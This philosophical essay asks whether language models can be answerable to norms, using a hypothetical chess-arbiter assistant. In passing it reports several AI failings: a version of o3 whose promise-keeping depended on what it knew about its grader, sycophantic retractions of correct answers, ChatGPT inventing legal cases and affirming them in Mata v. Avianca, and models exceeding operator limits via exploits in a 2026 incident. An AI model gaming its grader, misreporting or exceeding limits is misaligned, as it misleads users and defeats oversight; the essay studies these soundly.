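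The third premise depends on what "matters" means. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) defines a stake by behaviour: an agent has a stake in something if the agent acts differently when that thing is affected or threatened. By that definition, the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested had a stake in its grader's approval. But a thermostat would also have a stake in room temperature, and Haugeland plainly meant more than that. Anagnou and Salge speak of "as-if" stakes and make no claim about whether models have motives.

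### Six capacities

Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, breaks Haugeland's phrase down into capacities that one can look for separately. To be answerable for what it believes, a subject must be able to:

1. guide itself by the rules and norms of human practices;
2. turn its experience into commitments about what is so;
3. keep those commitments over time, as parts of one continuing standpoint;
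4. notice when they conflict with each other or with new evidence;
5. revise them when they prove mistaken, and be motivated to do so;
6. explain all this to others who ask.

Suppose a chess tournament gives its arbiter a language-model assistant connected to cameras, a copy of the Laws and a file of its past rulings. If the organisers changed the castling rule in that copy, the assistant's rulings would probably change too, which is some evidence of the first capacity. The evidence is mixed, because GPT-4o often failed to follow stated rules that contradicted what it had learned. For the second capacity, the assistant can produce the report "White may not castle" from images of a board, and its later steps will depend on that report, but whether the report is a commitment is the point in dispute.

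Rousse doubts that models have the third capacity, because in standard deployments a model doesn't retain what it learns from one conversation to the next. That is less true of agents, which Fenoglio (2026) describes in *Asymmetric Communication* as language models embedded in software that gives them lasting memory and tools. The assistant can therefore look up yesterday's ruling. Rousse would still ask whether it treats the ruling as a position it took or just as text in a file. A human arbiter who has forgotten the game must also rely on her notes, but she knows that the players will hold her to the rulings in them.

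Models can often point out a contradiction, but not reliably. Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested models on several uses of one rule. Most of the mistakes contradicted a correct program that the same model had written, although the model could not consult the program when it made them.

The assistant would readily explain its rulings, but its explanation might not give the real reason for them. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, cites research in which models wrote plausible reasoning for conclusions that came from how the prompt was framed. Fenoglio discusses a more direct test by Jack Lindsey, who inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and measured the effect on what the models reported about themselves. The models' awareness of their own states was limited and highly unreliable.

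The fifth capacity is revising commitments that prove mistaken. Rousse finds that current models yield very easily in conversation. If a user challenges a correct answer without giving grounds, a model often abandons it at once. A system that treated its answers as commitments would sometimes ask for evidence or keep its answer.

### Revising a commitment and changing state

According to Rousse, a model that replies "You are right, I was mistaken" is only producing a response that suits the conversation, not withdrawing a commitment because the world showed it to be false. Rousse says this "because" goes beyond causal updating, but does not say how we could tell whether it applies to a particular system.

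One way to test whether an assistant is answerable to a standard is to vary the challenge. Suppose the assistant has given 100 rulings, of which 90 are right, and after each one a player says only "I think that's wrong". If the assistant withdraws 70 per cent of the right rulings and 70 per cent of the wrong ones, it gives up 63 correct rulings and 7 mistaken ones. The challenges changed the assistant's state, but the correctness of a ruling did not affect whether the assistant withdrew it.

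Now suppose the players give grounds. If the assistant withdraws a ruling when someone points out a pawn it has overlooked, but keeps it when someone points out an irrelevant pawn, the grounds are affecting its ruling. We could also check whether it reconsiders other rulings that rest on the same misreading, and whether it still gives the corrected ruling the next day. Kripke's sceptic would say that this behaviour fits more than one rule, but it is the only kind of evidence we have about each other too.

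Rousse also requires an intrinsic motive. The system must resolve a conflict because it aims to get things right, not because doing so produces a more satisfying response. Researchers can test this by making the two aims diverge, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. Whether the late version kept its promise to a supervisor depended heavily on what it had read about the grader, so it did badly by this measure. An early version's behaviour depended much less on what it had read about the grader.

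A model's readiness to give way also seems to depend on its training. Rousse attributes it partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore learns to defer if the people comparing its answers prefer deference. Developers could instead reward models for standing by correct answers, but Sarma argues that nothing produced this way could be a response to a norm.

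### Whether maximising a score rules out norms

The argument is about control and sets aside whether a system feels anything. Sarma says that a system that responds to norms must treat some boundaries as ones it will not trade for anything else, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one. Training from human feedback combines everything that raters value into a single score, so each boundary becomes one weight among others. A system that maximises the score will cross a boundary whenever it gains enough elsewhere. It also never really stops, since some option always has the highest score. Sarma concludes that such systems cannot respond to norms, however capable they become.

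In Sarma's example, accuracy adds 100 points to the score, and the system sacrifices it as soon as doing so yields 101 points of user satisfaction. That can happen only if satisfaction can earn 101 points. If it can earn at most 10, the system will never give an answer it has identified as false to please a user. It will still risk a false answer, because a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 points is an average loss of 5, which is less than the 10 it might gain. People take such risks too. A conscientious chess arbiter may allow castling without reading the whole scoresheet, although there is a small chance that the king has moved and come back.

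A more basic objection is that the argument confuses how engineers trained a system with what the system does. Once training ends, the engineers can delete the model that computed the score, and the trained network will still turn text into probabilities for the next piece of text. Sarma anticipates this objection and says that the stages of training are "architectural commitments" that persist when the system is in use. But even if training made certain answers likely because they scored well, it does not follow that the network now chooses answers because of their scores.

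Sarma accepts this distinction for human beings. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but it left us with mechanisms that work in their own ways, and we do not calculate our reproductive success before keeping a promise. A critic can say the same of a trained network. Sarma's conclusion is about systems in which maximising an objective determines every change of state. It may well be true of them, but we would need further evidence that a language model is one.

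Training can produce models that pursue the score, as the late version of o3 suggests. But the early version came from the same training run, so training on a score cannot by itself explain the difference between them.

Sarma also argues that the capacity to stop must not depend on inference. If a system has to work out that its own processing has gone wrong, it relies on the processing it is checking, and it would need a further monitor to check the monitor. An interrupt ends the regress. Examples are the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove and the watchdog timer that restarts a frozen computer. This regress resembles Boghossian's and ends with the same problem, since a watchdog timer only responds to a missing signal. Engineers could add an interrupt to the sorter, but Sarma would call that external management, because the interrupt has to be part of the agent. But whether a chess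 program wired into the sorter's box is part of the sorter depends on whether we count only the original circuits or the whole box.

According to Sarma, outside observers can establish that a system lacks this interrupt but never that it has one. The evidence that models lack it is that they invent facts and flatter users. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call this sort of inference the performance–existence fallacy. Children make things up and walk off in the middle of conversations, and adults remember events that never happened, yet nobody concludes that they have no minds. Occasional failures are therefore poor evidence that models can't respond to norms, although the comparison does not show that they do.

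### Whether training can supply functions

If natural selection can give a hoverfly a standard it can fail to meet, perhaps training can do the same for a network. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, point out that language models have no evolutionary history, which makes it hard to apply biological accounts of norms to them. But Millikan allows that learning can produce new purposes, and a trained network has a history in which training kept some settings because of what they did.

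The sorter shows what such an account would imply. Suppose the clerk knew the Laws of Chess. Whenever the lamp correctly lit for an illegal castling under attack, the move was illegal because an enemy piece attacked one of the king's squares, and the clerk labelled it illegal for that reason. Attacks on the rook never contributed to a success. By Millikan's reasoning about the hoverfly, the lamp's function is then to respond to attacks on the king's squares. When it lights because a bishop on b7 attacks the rook, it fails to perform that function, even though the sorter is doing what its settings dispose it to do.

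Now suppose that the clerk shared Averbakh's misunderstanding and labelled moves illegal because an enemy piece attacked *some* square from king to rook. No training position revealed the mistake, so the labels and settings are the same. But the lamp's successes depended on the clerk's mistaken rule, so when it lights for the bishop on b7, it is performing its function.

So training can apparently supply a standard that goes beyond what a system is disposed to do, but the standard comes from whoever supplied the labels. One could also say that in both cases the lamp's function is just to match the clerk's labels, much as one can say a frog's is to catch small, dark, moving things. The history does not clearly support one description over the other.

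Language models have a more mixed history, because raters prefer some answers for being true and others for being flattering, and training strengthens whatever produced either kind. Truth and flattery therefore both help explain why a model's present settings survived. Anagnou and Salge add that a model learns "a statistical shadow of human behaviour" from human text, without the pressures that gave the behaviour its purpose. For example, a person may agree with a group to avoid its disapproval, and a model may copy this tendency even where nobody can disapprove.

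They also compare human feedback with training a dog to sit for a treat. The dog already wanted treats, whereas the model's only stake comes from the developers, along with the reward. This difference matters to whether the model cares, but not to whether it has a function, because a heart has a function without wanting anything. The function sets a standard that the heart can fail to meet, but it does not make the heart responsible for failing or give it any grasp of the standard.

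### Whether the outputs mean anything

If the assistant's report "White may not castle" has no meaning, it cannot be true or false, and the assistant has made no mistake about chess. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that such reports have no meaning, because words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right sort of intention, and language models cannot have such intentions.

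In one of their examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it really is. Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, although her words would be true on the reading that her listeners find natural. So her intention helps to determine what she said. More generally, the same sounds could belong to endlessly many languages, and something about the speaker must connect them to one. If Sita says that there is something in the boot, we need to know whether she is speaking British or Canadian English.

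The intention need not be conscious. Sita only needs a concept of the animal that leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even that. Before a model processes a text, software splits it into short pieces, called tokens, and gives each one a number that stays the same whatever the token means in that text. The network could equally have been trained on proteins or brain scans, and it receives no indication that its numbers stand for words. Since it learned only to predict tokens, they argue, any beliefs it has would be about tokens.

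The claim about numbers holds only at the point where text enters the network. Arai and Tsugawa explain that a transformer then builds different internal representations of the same word in different contexts, such as "bank" in a sentence about rivers and in one about money. A model could therefore distinguish the two sorts of bat in a way that affects what it writes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can repeat their point that any set of internal states has many possible interpretations, but Kripke's sceptic says the same about people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye assume that Sita's concept of a bat already stands for bats, and they would have to explain why a model's representation could not.

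Philosophers who think meaning depends on facts outside the speaker's head have another reply. Suppose Lucy knows nothing about the mathematician Peano except a false statement on a website. When she repeats it, she still refers to Peano, because the name reached her from people who used it for him. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computer scientist Tal Linzen argue that the words in a model's training data also have a history of meaningful use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must intend to use the name as others do. Kripke pointed out that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and decided to give it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer refer to the emperor when he used it.

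They also imagine a community that writes exactly the same texts as English speakers but means wildly different things by them. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same settings as one trained on ours, so they argue that the meanings make no difference to the model. But if meaning depends partly on things outside the head, the same argument would wrongly show that meanings make no difference to people either, because someone with a brain just like Sita's, in a place where "bat" names a different species, would mean something else by it. It is also hard to imagine the case in detail. People write that it is raining largely because it is raining, and if the words had meant something else, they would probably have written different texts.

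Hattiangadi and Schoubye think we merely pretend that models mean something, as someone might pretend that an ant's trail in the sand meant something if it happened to spell "a bat is stuck in the window". If pressed, that person would admit that the trail has no meaning of its own. Cappelen and Dever deny that we are pretending or speaking loosely when we say that ChatGPT answered a question. They start from such everyday observations. On their view, if we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France and it answers, it understood the question. They also hold that answering a question involves knowing something, knowing involves believing, and acting involves intending, and they conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. If they are right, it is answerable at least to the truth, since anything that has beliefs can have false ones.

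Cappelen and Dever also criticise people who describe how a model works and conclude that it is "just" autocomplete. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are more careful, because they say what models lack and why meaning requires it. But their step from "it learned to predict tokens" to "its beliefs could only be about tokens" has a similar weakness, and resembles Sarma's step from a system's training to what it does.

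Observations are a weak starting point because we can make the same ones about systems that we don't credit with understanding. We could say that the sorter "told" us a move was illegal, but nobody would infer that it knew the rules. We can presumably say more about ChatGPT because of everything else it can do, such as explaining its answer or applying it to a new case. Our confidence that it understood the question should then depend on how well it does those things, not on the first observation alone.

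### Whether standing comes only from other people

Fenoglio thinks that all these debates are misdirected because they are about what goes on inside the machine. On Brandom's view, a speaker has commitments and entitlements because people keep score on each other. Fenoglio argues that in an exchange with a language model, people do all the scorekeeping. They decide whether an output is correct and bear the consequences of acting on it, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. A more capable model does not change this, although its fluency makes people's role easier to forget.

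The criterion is therefore "not behavioral but positional". Something can undertake a commitment only if it has a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction it, and where it bears the consequences of losing an entitlement. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a place, but denies that we could ever infer from their abilities that they have one.

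This view cannot be quite right if it means that abilities play no part in who gets a position. A club could start scolding the sorter for its errors and stop relying on it for a week after each one, but the sorter would still have undertaken no commitments. Children gain their position gradually, as they learn to answer challenges and to challenge others. So what a system can do seems relevant to whether people could sensibly give it a position, even if it has none until they do.

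Suppose the tournament lets players challenge the assistant's rulings. The assistant must defend them by citing the Laws, it may question the human arbiter's rulings, and after too many errors it loses the right to rule alone. Much of the scorekeeping is now mutual. Fenoglio could object that losing this right is not a consequence *for the assistant*. That may be so, but this objection repeats Haugeland's point about care, which concerns the system as well as its position.

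Arai and Tsugawa are more willing to apply Brandom's theory to models. They suggest that negative human feedback works like a sanction and makes some outputs correct and others incorrect. In a newer method, models evaluate and reinforce each other's outputs without people. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge several difficulties, including that Brandom reserves concepts for rational beings and that models process continuous quantities, while his theory needs distinct propositions.

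Their claim that truth for these models depends on consensus raises a greater difficulty. They imagine replacing "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout a model's training data, and say the model would probably come to believe it. If raters also approved the answer, it would be true by this standard, whatever colour apples are. This standard has the flaw Haugeland found in social accounts. Brandom avoids that flaw by denying that anyone's verdict is final, including the majority's. A model that penalises another's answer may also be wrong, so its penalties cannot by themselves make the answer incorrect.

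### Three tests for norms among agents

Anagnou and Salge propose tests for norms that do not require anyone to settle whether the agents understand anything. The first asks whether the members of a group become more alike in some respect. The second asks what keeps them alike. If all the animals in a dry landscape drink at one pool, the landscape explains it. To rule out such cases, researchers remove the agents' means of rewarding and punishing each other and see whether the similarity disappears. (A habit that survives still counts if the same group once maintained it in this way.)

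The third test is whether similar groups can settle on different behaviour. Financial firms race to trade faster because each loses money if a rival is quicker. On the route between Chicago and New York, a new cable cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. This competition always pushes firms towards the highest possible speed, whereas a country that drives on the left could just as well have chosen the right.

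An experiment on conformity fails the second test. Researchers showed a model several participants' wrong answers and found that it often gave up its correct answer. The other participants were only lines of text, so they could not reward or punish anyone. By contrast, Anagnou and Salge find a norm in a game where two agents from a population of 24 each choose one of ten names. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each population settles on one name, which can differ between populations. But in a follow-up study with two names to choose from, populations above a certain size always settled on the same one. Anagnou and Salge no longer count the convention as a norm above that size, which ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the names.

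Fenoglio also discusses the naming game, and says that its conventions become norms only if people eventually treat them as norms. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Anagnou and Salge ask what keeps a pattern going, which an experimenter can find out by intervening, while Fenoglio asks who is accountable for departures from it.

Passing the tests does not show that a departure is a mistake. Anagnou and Salge describe pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. The algorithms arrived at different prices over 1,000 runs with identical settings. This appears to pass all three tests, but an algorithm that lowers its price has not made a mistake, even though the others punish it.

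The third test also excludes many of the most important standards. Any community that adds should find that 68 + 57 is 125. No community could have settled on 5 instead, and we do not consider arithmetic a lesser standard for that reason. The tests suit conventions such as greetings, which Anagnou and Salge designed them for, but they cannot show whether a model is answerable to arithmetic or logic.

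They caution that an agent may respond to a penalty by apologising and promising to change, and then carry on as before, so they measure what agents do rather than what agents say about it. The caution applies more widely, and the same measure would also identify the sorter with a printer attached.

### Responsibility and moral status

In a 2023 American case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. Sarma argues that the lawyers treated an instrument as a witness, and that because such a system cannot bear responsibility, all of it falls on the people who design, deploy and operate the system. If so, there is no "responsibility gap" in which nobody is to blame for what an autonomous system does.

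But philosophers worried about this gap because nobody may be able to foresee or control what a system does, and that worry remains even if the system is only an instrument. Fenoglio considers an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face reported in July 2026, in which models pursuing a benchmark goal combined several exploits and exceeded their operators' intended limits. Fenoglio accepts that a system can act beyond human control in this way, but holds that the people who set the goal, the permissions and the limits remain accountable. That policy is sensible, and it would be sensible even if the system had standing of its own, just as employers often answer for what their employees do although the employees are responsible too.

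Human responsibility is also worth less if the people who check a system's work have no time to check it properly. Sarma warns that as outputs come faster, companies will raise quotas until doctors and lawyers look only for the expected features and format. They would then check for correlates of good work, as the sorter does.

Rousse separates the question of whether a being is answerable, meaning that we can hold it to account, from the question of whether we can wrong it. We can plausibly wrong a being that has experiences, and if there is a real chance that an AI system has them, its developers should take precautions. A cat that expects food when it hears a tin opener probably has experiences, so we can wrong it, but it can't ask whether its expectation is justified, and we don't hold it responsible the way we do people. Rousse treats the capacities behind answerability as necessary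 for moral agency but not sufficient, since others must also recognise the agent as a participant.

The reverse combination, a system that is competent with norms but experiences nothing, would be stranger. Rousse mentions that the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton have recently speculated that such a system could exist. We could demand reasons from it and hold it to its commitments, but we could not wrong it. Developers can also copy and replace models, which complicates answerability further. If a hundred copies of the tournament assistant make the same bad ruling, and the developer replaces them all with last month's version, it is unclear which of them made the mistake, or whether anything remains that could withdraw the ruling.

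Rousse's account also leaves unclear whether a system without experience could be answerable. Rousse presents the six capacities as elements of giving a damn about what is so, and the fifth includes a motive to correct mistakes. But Rousse also says that a system without experience could not give a damn, because it would have nothing at risk. If the motive requires experience, nothing without experience could be answerable, and developers who built an answerable system would owe it precautions as well. If it doesn't, the motive may consist in how a system behaves when being right conflicts with being rewarded, which researchers can already test.
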